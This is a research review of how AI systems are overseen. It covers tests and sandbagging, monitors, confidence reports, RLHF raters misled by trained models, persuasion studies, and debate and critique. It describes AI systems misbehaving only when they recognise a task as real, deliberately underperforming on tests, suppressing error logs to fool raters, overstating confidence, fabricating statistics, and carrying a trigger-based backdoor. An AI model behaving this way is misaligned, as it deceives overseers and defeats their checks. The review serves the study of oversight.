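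Given enough tests, even systems that misbehave only occasionally are likely to be screened out. A system that misbehaves on 5% of tasks has only about a 0.6% chance of passing 100 tests. The tests also deter a system that would misbehave if it knew the task was real. Suppose it gains 50 by misbehaving on a real task and loses 1 by getting caught in a test. With 99 tests for every real task, misbehaving brings an average gain of 0.5 and an average loss of 0.99, so the system behaves well.

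This fails if the system can recognise tests. Suppose 95% of real tasks look real to it, but only 5% of tests do. When a task looks real, the chance that it is real rises from 1% to about 16%. Misbehaving then has an expected gain of about 8 and an expected loss of 0.84. The principal would need more than 950 tests per real task to restore good behaviour, compared with just over 50 if tests and real tasks looked the same. If the system never mistook a test for real work, no number of tests would be enough, because it would pass them all and then misbehave on real tasks.

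Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which leading models distinguished records of tests from records of real use with accuracy well above chance. They also point out that a system need not reason about tests to behave differently when tested. If developers retrain or remove every system they catch misbehaving, the remaining systems may be those that misbehave only where oversight is weak.

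### Sandbagging as a screening problem

Tests of ability have a similar weakness, because a system can deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues build their theory on the idea that a system can hide a capability but can't fake one. A weak programmer, for example, can't pass a programming test by trying to look strong. They assume that the overseer commits to a rule linking test results to permissions or rewards. The rule has to make it worthwhile for the system to show its true ability and then to act as instructed, since a system could hide an ability in testing and use it later.

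Whether testing helps depends on how bias changes with capability. In the spending example, suppose a weaker system can manage projects up to 0.8 and has a bias of 0.1, while a stronger one can manage projects up to 1 and has a bias of 0.4. A firm that knew which system it had would let the weaker one use its full range and limit the stronger one to 0.6. But the stronger system can deliberately fail the harder tests and receive the limit of 0.8 instead, so the firm can't set a lower limit for a system that scores higher. If the two systems are equally likely, the best the firm can do is set a limit of about 0.71 for both, which it could do without testing.

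If the biases are reversed, the firm's preferred limits are 0.6 for the weaker system and 0.9 for the stronger one. The stronger system now gains by showing what it can do, and the weaker one can't imitate it, so the firm does as well as if it had known each system's ability and bias. Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of capabilities. When systems of middling ability are the most biased, the firm gives many of them a common limit and relaxes it for systems that can prove they are stronger.

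Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all tie the deployment of a model to its measured capabilities, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Where those safeguards restrict what the model may do, they give more capable models less freedom, which encourages sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests). Making the tests harder doesn't remove the problem, because a strong system can fail a hard test as easily as an easy one. The theory also assumes that the developer knows how a system's bias changes with its capability, but in practice this is one of the main things developers want to learn from testing.

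In a second example, Bergemann and colleagues assume that every system is fully capable and only its bias is uncertain. Every system can then imitate every other, so a single limit is best, provided that none of the possible biases is too large. The best limit is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias. Knowing less about the bias can reduce the average loss. If the bias is certainly 0.4, the best limit is 0.6 and the average loss is about 0.075. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5, the best limit is about 0.59 and the average loss falls slightly, to about 0.073, because the less biased system uses its freedom well and the limit restrains the more biased one. When the average bias is below about a third and there is little uncertainty, knowing more reduces the loss.

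### A monitor with its own bias

An overseer who can't observe a system's bias might use a weaker AI system that can, perhaps by reading the stronger system's chain of thought. In Bergemann and colleagues' version, this monitor learns the system's bias, b, but doesn't know θ and can't do the work itself. The monitor also has its own bias, w, and would like the system to choose θ + w.

The human decides how much power the monitor has. It might only approve or reject the system's involvement, with a rejection setting spending at 0.5. It might choose which spending levels the system may use. Or it might set the system's rewards. If it sets rewards, it can deduct 2(b − w) for each unit of spending, a. The system then maximises

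−(a − θ − b)² − 2(b − w)a

This is greatest when a = θ + w. The monitor's bias, w, has replaced the system's own, so the human's loss is w² whatever the system's bias was.

| Monitor's power | Human's loss when b = 0.4 and w = 0.1 | Human's loss when b = 0.1 and w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Choose the permitted levels | 0.088 | 0.245 |
| Set the rewards | 0.01 | 0.25 |

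In both cases, a monitor that can only approve or reject lets the system act freely. Letting the monitor set rewards cuts the human's loss from 0.16 to 0.01 in the first case but raises it from 0.01 to 0.25 in the second. Always spending 0.5 would give a loss of only 0.083, so in the first case a monitor that can only approve or reject leaves the human worse off than having no AI system. The monitor always benefits from more power, because it can bring the system's choices closer to its own. Letting the monitor set rewards is better for the human than letting the system act freely only if the monitor is less biased than the system.

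Bergemann and colleagues then show how the human can keep the monitor's bias from affecting the result. The human writes a menu of reward schedules in advance, one for each bias the system might have, and the monitor may only pick from it. The schedule for a bias of 0.4 deducts 0.8 per unit of spending, which cancels that bias and leads the system to choose θ. A monitor with w = 0.1 would prefer the schedule for 0.3, which would leave the system with a bias of 0.1.

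To prevent this, every schedule also permits two extreme actions far outside the normal range, such as spending 1.6 or −0.6, but no others outside that range. The human sets the rewards for these actions so that the system avoids them when the monitor has picked the right schedule. If the monitor picks the schedule for 0.3 instead, the system's preferred amount goes above 1 whenever θ is above 0.9, and the system jumps to 1.6. The other 90% of the time, the system spends exactly the amount the monitor prefers, but the monitor's average loss is still about 0.030, compared with 0.01 under the right schedule. The low extreme action deters a monitor that would otherwise overstate the bias.

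For this, the human only needs to know a limit on how large w could be, not w itself. A larger limit requires more extreme actions. If w could be as large as 0.5 in either direction, the upper action must be above about 2.6.

The construction also assumes that the monitor reads the system's bias perfectly and that the system responds to the rewards exactly as calculated. Mistakes can cause large losses because the construction relies on extreme actions. If an honest monitor misreads a bias of 0.4 as 0.3, the system still chooses 1.6 a tenth of the time, and the human's loss is about 0.051, five times the loss from letting a monitor with a bias of 0.1 set the rewards freely. An extreme action wastes money when the decision is about spending, but in medicine or security the human may be unable to allow one at all, even as a threat.

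Bergemann and colleagues also consider two systems with opposing biases and make each system's reward depend on the difference between their actions. If the human knows how one bias relates to the other, that difference reveals both biases, and the rewards can bring both systems' actions close to θ. This result does not hold if the biases vary independently.

These examples all cover a single round of work. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the approach to systems whose aims and abilities change over time, and whose current behaviour affects what they are allowed to do later. Future permissions then become a reward, which gives an overseer a reason to grant autonomy in stages.

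### Letting the system decide when to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) leaves part of the oversight decision to the system. At each step, the system either acts or asks, and at the same time the human either trusts or oversees it. The human can change the action or shut the system down only if the system asks while the human is overseeing.

Overman and Bayati's main guarantee applies when the game has a shared score, called a potential. Whenever either player gains by changing only its own behaviour, the shared score rises by the same amount. If the system gains 2 by acting instead of asking, the shared score rises by 2, and this score is also part of the human's payoff. The rest of the human's payoff could still fall, so Overman and Bayati rule this out with an assumption based on the idea that asking is burdensome. The human is then no worse off when the system benefits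 from more autonomy.

The first test of the idea used a simulated grid where an existing system took a short route through lava. The simulated human knew nothing about the goal and, when overseeing, picked a random move that avoided the lava. After training, the system asked the human near the lava, acted alone elsewhere, and reached its goal without entering the lava. In a second test, two 30-billion-parameter language models played the system and the human on tasks such as granting access to a smart lock. Training reduced safety violations there too.

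Overman and Bayati say a designer should build the shared score into the game through costs and penalties. This approach is reasonable for a system that makes unintentional mistakes and learns from the penalties. It gives little protection against a system with unknown aims, which may have other reasons to act without asking.

### Overstating confidence

A user can also decide when to rely on a system by asking how confident it is. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model a system that knows its chance of success on each task and reports high or low confidence. The user then hands over the task for a fee or does it herself at greater cost. Some systems always report honestly, while others aim to earn as many fees as possible. The user can't tell which kind she has, and sees how well it performs only if she hands over the task.

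In equilibrium, a fee-seeking system is never fully honest in its reports, at least when they affect its earnings. If the user believed every report was honest, she would treat a failure after a high-confidence report as bad luck. The system could then claim high confidence on a hard task without damaging its reputation. How much it exaggerates depends on the value of future fees and how well its reputation would survive a failure. It may sometimes claim low confidence on an easy task, but only if the user believes most systems are dishonest.

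Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the system's position and told it the true chance of success, so that any exaggeration came from the incentives and not from misjudging its chances. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points outside the game and 19.2 points inside it. When it reported at least 90% confidence, its accuracy fell from 86.8% outside the game to 74% inside it.

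They calculated that with this pattern of reporting, a trusting user would lose 68% of what she could gain from an honest system. A sceptical user who knew the pattern could recover less than a third of that loss. She couldn't recover the rest because the system gives the same report for tasks it can do and tasks it can't. The calculations assume that the user behaves as the theoretical model prescribes, and the experiment tested only one language model, in a setting that gave it a reason to exaggerate. The experiment shows that incentives can distort reports of confidence, but not how often they do so in commercial products.

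### Whether agency theory fits AI

The economist Robin Hanson has used agency theory to argue against one account of catastrophic risk from AI. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had described futures in which AI systems pursue measurable substitutes for what people want, or seek influence for themselves, until people lose control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson replied that people's losses from imperfect agents probably grow roughly in proportion to the work the agents do, as do agency rents, the benefits an agent can extract because the principal can't monitor it perfectly. Hanson reads Christiano as fearing that losses from AI systems would grow so fast that people would end up worse off than before.

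Christiano doesn't think his account requires unusually large rents. AI systems could earn ordinary rents for years, and the worst harm could come later, from how they used the influence they had built up. Agency models calculate what an agent can extract from a task but usually leave out what it does afterwards, so they are compatible with Christiano's account but provide little evidence for it.

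Agency models are even less informative about accidents in which a system does something harmful that nobody had foreseen. Most of them exclude such accidents by assuming that the principal knows every action the agent could take. Bergemann and colleagues partly relax this assumption. Their designer doesn't know which actions a system can carry out, but does have a complete list of the possibilities.

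Economists have also produced few models in which the agent is more capable than the principal. Hanson has pointed out that these don't show huge additional rents. But so few models provide only weak evidence, because results in this field depend heavily on details. In the monitor example, changing two numbers turned a sixteenfold improvement into a 25-fold deterioration. Agency models also tend to assume that someone enforces the contract. For an AI system, the contract consists largely of its training and its software permissions, which hold only as long as the system can't get around them.

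The theory may be more useful for estimating how large rents will be in particular kinds of work. Rents should be higher when tasks are harder to check and lower when there is more competition. Competition among AI systems could be strong because developers can copy a system cheaply.

It is also unclear whether an AI system has preferences for such models to describe. Bergemann and colleagues reply that if a system's choices are consistent enough, an economist can describe them as if the system were maximising something, whether or not its preferences are mental states. Economists already do this for people without knowing how the brain makes each choice. Bergemann and colleagues cite studies in which GPT models often passed standard tests of consistent choice, and larger models chose more consistently than smaller ones. They accept that measured preferences can change with the prompt, so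 a result may hold only for a given set of instructions.

This reply justifies using the models where behaviour is stable. But a summary of past choices covers only situations that someone observed, and an overseer most needs to predict what a system will do when nobody is checking. If the system behaves differently in tests, the preferences an economist infers from those tests will give wrong predictions of its unchecked behaviour.

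## Experiments on evaluators misled by systems trained to please them

In the basic inspection game, a check always reveals whether an answer is good. Human checks are less reliable, and a system trained on their results can learn to produce incorrect answers that pass.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between the approval of one hurried rater and correctness, which may take several experts with unlimited time to establish. RLHF rewards neither directly, because its reward comes from a model that predicts raters' choices and inherits the raters' weaknesses.

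Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly. Raters approve every correct answer and catch 60% of the wrong ones, so they approve 70% of all answers. The model can raise that figure by getting more answers right or by making its wrong answers harder to catch. If raters catch only 30% of the wrong answers, approval rises to 85%, although the model still gets half the questions wrong. Training on approval rewards both changes, and the second may be easier to learn.

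Wen and colleagues cite studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or sycophantic. In a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. The model could also mislead people, but the researchers tested this only after telling it to be deceptive.

### When the rater sees a clean log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who see only part of what a system did, a condition called partial observability. In its main example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The rater sees only a log. The assistant can add a command that suppresses error messages, so a failed installation leaves no trace in the log.

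The table uses one of their settings, in which the rater thinks an assistant that leaves a log with no mention of CUDA is equally likely to have hidden a failure or never tried.

| After installing the driver | What the log shows about CUDA | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant stops | Nothing | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA installation succeeds | Success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA installation fails, error logged | Error | −4 | −4 |
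| CUDA installation fails, error hidden | Nothing | −5 | −2 |

The rater values a silent log at −2, the average of 1 and −5, so a hidden failure looks better than a visible one even though it is the worst outcome. If the installation succeeds half the time, normal logging is worth 3.5 on average and suppressing errors is worth 3. But the rater sees suppressing errors as worth 4.5, so training on the rater's choices teaches the assistant to suppress errors.

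Lang and colleagues assume that a rater who compares two runs prefers the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where d is how much better the first run looks and β measures how consistently the rater picks the better-looking one. With β = 1, the rater prefers the hidden failure to the logged one about 88% of the time. Given enough comparisons, the developer can work backwards from these percentages to the differences in value. But these are differences in how good the runs looked, and standard RLHF treats them as differences in how good the runs were.

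A rater's suspicion helps less than one might expect, because a logged error proves that the system failed, while a log that shows no errors leaves some chance that nothing went wrong. In this example, the system gains by hiding errors unless the rater is more than 83% sure that such a log conceals a failure.

Lang and colleagues call this behaviour deceptive inflation. It makes the rater overestimate the system's work by more, on average, than the best behaviour would, and it also looks better to the rater. They define a second failure, overjustification, in which the system gets the rater to underestimate its work less but does worse work as a result. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much she did last week, leaving no time to plan the next week.

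A very suspicious rater can cause overjustification. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only one time in ten, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log means a failure was hidden. The assistant should install the driver and stop, which is worth 1. But the rater values stopping at −4.4, while openly trying to install CUDA is worth −2.5 on average. Training therefore teaches the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because this shows that it isn't hiding anything.

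Lang and colleagues assume that the same events always produce the same log. They prove that if training on appearances selects behaviour that isn't truly the best, and the best behaviour doesn't look best, the selected behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

A developer could try to correct for what the rater can't see. In four small tests with a simulated rater, Lang and colleagues gave the training method an exact account of the rater's beliefs. It found the best behaviour in three cases where standard RLHF failed, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth case, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the method can't work out from the rater's choices how much she values each version. Developers don't have such an exact account of real raters'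 beliefs. Lang and colleagues also acknowledge that real people don't calculate expected values or form beliefs about every detail of a complex system.

### Training on approval and testing with people

Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with real raters and ordinary training methods. They used two small language models, each with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems.

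The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments and once with general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The full benchmark had an average of 34 tests per problem.

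People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 raters for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The 10 raters for the programming task, all students experienced in Python, had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

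| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. A developer who measured only approval would have concluded that the programming model had improved by 14 points. The false positive rate in the last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so its increase doesn't come from a change in which problems the model failed. In the first reading test, the raters ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

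The raters put at least as much effort into judging the model's output after its training as before. The reading raters used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for more than 70% of the reading raters in each test and for nine of the ten programmers. The statistical evidence is weaker for programming (p = 0.049) than for reading (p = 0.003) because there were so few programmers.

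The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The untrained model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so raters relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program passed all four of a rater's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's.

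To test whether the reward was the cause, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often. Reinforcement learning alone therefore didn't produce the effect, which came mainly from what the developers rewarded. Developers can train on correctness where they can check it automatically, but they often collect human ratings because they can't.

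Deterrence also weakens when work is more misleading, because auditors miss more faults. In the earlier inspection example, good answers became worthwhile for the solver only once a bad one had a 25% chance of being caught. An auditor who misses 30% of faults must check about 36% of answers to create that chance. If the miss rate rises to 48%, the auditor must check about 48% of answers. The programming raters' false positive rate rose by a similar amount, about 18 percentage points.

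Wen and colleagues note that they studied only two kinds of task and did not compare raters of different skill. They also note that they asked raters only whether each output was right or wrong, and that raters who give more detailed feedback might be harder to mislead.

### By-product or deliberate deception

A system can mislead evaluators in these ways without intending to. Lang and colleagues borrow a definition under which a system deceives if it systematically creates false beliefs while pursuing something other than the truth. The assistant that suppresses error messages meets this definition, even if it has no concept of a rater. Other researchers use the word only for intentional acts. Deceptive alignment is a still narrower idea, in which a system behaves well in training as part of a plan to act differently later.

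Wen and colleagues call the behaviour they found unintended, whereas earlier researchers had often produced misleading models on purpose. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, for example, researchers trained a model to write subtly vulnerable code whenever its instructions contained a certain trigger. A probe, a small program that looks for telltale patterns in a model's internal activity, could detect this sabotage almost perfectly. Wen and colleagues built a similar probe and tried many settings, but it did little better than guessing on their own programming model.

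The programming model may have had no internal sign of wrongdoing to find, because it had only learned a style of programming that passes simple tests. Alternatively, the probe may have tested for the wrong pattern. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, but the difference matters for oversight, because a method that detects deliberate lies would miss the convincing errors of a model that can't distinguish them from its correct answers. Better rewards could help with such a model, though they may be less reliable against one that can detect when it is being tested.

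### Persuasion without training on approval

Wen and colleagues tested models that are old and small by current standards. Newer evidence comes from research on persuasion, which tests how easily people's views can be changed but not whether training on approval makes systems mislead them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI-generated content can match human-written content in influence experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with skilled people who had strong incentives to win.

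In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed the position by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told which kind of partner they had. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI systems' lead (points) |
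|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Before a second round, 43 of them practised against the AI system and saw what it would have written at key moments in their earlier conversations. By a separate estimate within each round, the AI systems' lead over the debaters was 6.0 points before this coaching and 4.1 points after.

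When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly the coached debaters' length and speed, the systems were no longer more persuasive than the debaters. Normally the systems wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With these limits, the systems also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims closely tracked the size of the shift in opinion. This is consistent with earlier studies cited in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which found that factual detail mattered more than tailoring messages to the listener, although another study cited there found that tailoring made messages significantly more persuasive.

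The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After talking to an AI system or one of 18 professional fundraisers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI system raised donations by about 21p per person and the fundraisers by about 7p.

Most of these effects faded. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on a new donation decision was undetectable after about four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the results may not extend to people with established relationships. They may also not extend to speech.

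Participants who changed their minds were not necessarily misled, since the policy questions had no correct answer and they may have learned something true. An AI system that argues persuasively for a correct answer would help a rater. Hackenburg and colleagues also instructed the systems to persuade, so the experiments show what the systems can do when asked, but not whether they would mislead someone checking their work.

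Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods, which is more relevant to oversight. Whether they thought a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. A reviewer who can look things up should do better, but only if there is time. Checking 37 claims at two minutes each would take more than an hour. Limiting the length of an AI system's argument, or having a second system challenge its claims in a debate, might therefore help a reviewer, but the persuasion experiments didn't test whether either leads to more accurate judgements.

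### From experiments to deployed systems

The short time limits probably made Wen and colleagues' raters easier to mislead than careful professionals would be. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or perhaps 3,800 words. Reading one at 250 words a minute would take 15 minutes, but the raters had three. Giving more time to the people who supply the training data may not be enough to prevent this, though. People with no time limit made the judgements behind the first reading reward, and training on those judgements still produced a model that misled the hurried raters.

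Tools would help most when raters don't already have any. The programming raters could already run code, but the trained model still misled them because its faulty programs passed the simple tests the raters wrote. A company with a large, well-designed test suite would catch many more of these faults.

Using several raters helps less than it seems. If three raters each approve a wrong program 47.9% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will approve it about 47% of the time. At the 70.2% rate in the second reading test, a majority vote would raise the rate to about 79%. Requiring all three to approve would lower it to about 35%, but would also reject more correct answers. Raters who fall for the same invented statistic don't make independent mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller still.

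Other features of the experiment may have made the raters perform better than they would in practice. Wen and colleagues trained their raters and dropped those who were careless or simply agreed with the model, whereas much of the feedback developers collect comes from anonymous users who may spend a minute on each comparison. Many of the outputs were also wrong, which gave the raters more reason to be suspicious than reviewers of a mostly reliable system would have.

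Harder tasks also hide more from the rater. A rater in the reading test could in principle find the answer in the passage, while someone supervising an agent may face thousands of lines of logs, or only the agent's own summary. Writing that summary gives the agent another way to make its work look good. Lang and colleagues' analysis leaves out this case because it assumes that what the rater sees depends only on what happened, not on how the system describes it.

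These differences point in opposite directions, and the experiments don't show which is larger. Wen and colleagues' figures show that ordinary training on approval can make a model's errors harder to catch, even for people who can test its work. The figures have little value as estimates of how often a current commercial system misleads its users, because today's systems are far more capable and their developers combine human ratings with other rewards.

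## Debate and critique before a weaker judge, in theory and experiment

A judge, the person or weaker model that decides whether a stronger model's answer is right, may be able to check one small part of an answer but not the whole. In debate, two AI systems dispute an answer, each wins only if the other loses, and the judge examines only the last point on which they disagree. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly.

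### Checking one number out of 1,024

Suppose an AI system claims that a firm's 1,024 expense items add up to $512,000, when the correct total is $511,000. Adding up the list would take the judge 1,023 additions. In a debate, the system has to give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks only that the two subtotals add up to $512,000. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong. The opposing system points to a wrong one, and the first system then has to split that half the same way.

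The disputed part of the list shrinks from 1,024 items to 512, then 256, and after ten splits to a single item. The judge looks up that item and finds, for example, that the system put $1,450 where the receipt shows $450. The judge has done ten additions and one look-up, and a list of a million items would need only 20 splits. The system can choose where to hide the extra $1,000 but can't get rid of it, because each pair of subtotals has to add up to the figure it gave before. If its total was right, it can give true subtotals throughout and will win wherever its opponent points.

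The opponent, rather than the judge, now has to add up the list, because it must identify which half is wrong. It also has a more dependable reason to look for faults than the auditor in the inspection game, who stops checking when faults are rare. The opponent gains nothing by conceding, so it keeps attacking even when most answers are right. But it also gains from any false accusation that the judge believes.

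Irving and colleagues intended debate as a way to train AI systems, which can then answer without a debate. A developer can also train a model to predict the judge's verdicts, so that people judge only some of the debates.

### What the 2018 proof covers

The proof concerns judges who work in polynomial time, meaning that their effort grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a judge can settle questions that are easy to answer. By checking one system's answer, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify, such as a sudoku. With two systems taking turns, the judge can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number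 of turns. Two perfect players play one game, and the judge applies the rules and counts the score without needing to understand the moves.

The theorem assumes that both systems play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and it replaces the human judge with an algorithm that makes no mistakes. Any evidence the systems reveal has to be genuine, since debating how a coin landed is useless if the judge never sees the coin. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies. For debates in ordinary language, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which only experiments can test.

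In one published example of debate, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might change their mind after every statement, so a debate that stops too early can give the wrong answer.

The only experiment in "AI safety via debate" used a simple image classifier as the judge. The classifier saw six pixels of a handwritten digit, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal. These conditions favour debate because the agents could reveal only real pixels, whereas agents debating in sentences can make false claims.

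### Flaws that nobody can find cheaply

Debate can fail badly if the debaters don't have unlimited computing power. Suppose the opponent knows from the firm's bank balance that the total is wrong, but lacks the computing power to add up either half of the list. It has to guess which half to challenge, and guess again each of the ten times the list is halved. If only one of the 1,024 items is false, the opponent reaches it one time in 1,024. Otherwise the judge looks up a correct item and the false total wins.

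In a debate, a dishonest system can produce a long argument containing a flaw that an honest opponent would need an impractical amount of computing to find. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. The dishonest system may be unable to locate the flaw either. The judge will often be wrong if it accepts every argument in which nobody has found a flaw, but rejecting all such arguments would also mean rejecting long arguments that are sound.

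*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that the honest side can win with a practical amount of computing, even if its opponent has far more. The guarantee covers questions that someone could settle by following a procedure of manageable length, consulting human judgement at some steps. The honest system carries out the procedure and records each step, so it can defend any step that its opponent disputes. The guarantee doesn't apply when a system recognises the right answer from patterns in its training data but has no such procedure.

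In 2025, the same three researchers proposed prover-estimator debate for arguments that break a claim into smaller claims. One system, the prover, lists the smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability and doesn't have to name the false one. The prover then picks one probability and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. A prover that doesn't know where its own argument fails has no reliable way to pick. An honest system can therefore win with about as much computing as its opponent.

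This result requires a stable argument, in which small changes to the probabilities of the smaller claims barely affect the conclusion. A chain of 1,024 steps that all have to hold is unstable. If each step is 99.9% likely and the steps are independent, the chance that all hold is about 36%. The method therefore probably suits conclusions that rest on several separate lines of evidence better than it suits long proofs.

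### Consultancy and other comparisons

Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an assigned answer and replies to the judge's questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced this comparison in 2023, using questions about a text that the judge couldn't read in full. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in those consultancies to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence.

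In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges who couldn't see the text being debated. Making the debaters more persuasive, without retraining them, made the judges more accurate, whereas more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. Debate beat consultancy, but when the judge could see all the material, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

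Consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat because, as Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, a judge who always hears both sides has an obvious advantage over one who half the time hears only the wrong side. Open consultancy, in which the system chooses the answer it defends, is closer to how people use AI systems. In the 2024 experiments with model judges, debate had no consistent overall benefit over open consultancy, though judges did better with debate when the system had chosen a wrong answer.

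A judge can also score well under open consultancy without providing any oversight. If a system is right 90% of the time, a judge who believes everything it says will be too. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore measure how much a system gains by arguing for the truth. Suppose the judge gives the true answer a probability of 80% when the system argues for it, and gives the false answer 60% when the system argues for that. The measure is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, about 0.29. In a small test with 100 school mathematics questions and one model as the judge, debate gave truthful arguments the largest advantage. Consultancy did worse than having the judge answer without hearing from the system.

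### When a critic helps a weaker model

A critic model looks for flaws in another model's work. William Saunders and colleagues (2022) and Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise.

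In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong. The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. In open consultancy, the model that wrote the answer also defended it. In debate, a second copy of that model acted as the critic, said whether it agreed, and argued for its view.

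The researchers scored the labels by macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If most answers were right, a judge that approved everything would score well on plain accuracy. The last column below shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked for itself (consultancy → debate) |
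|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The gains are statistically significant only for the first three pairs. For these pairs, debate reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge approved by 7 to 10 points and barely changed the share of correct answers it rejected. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points.

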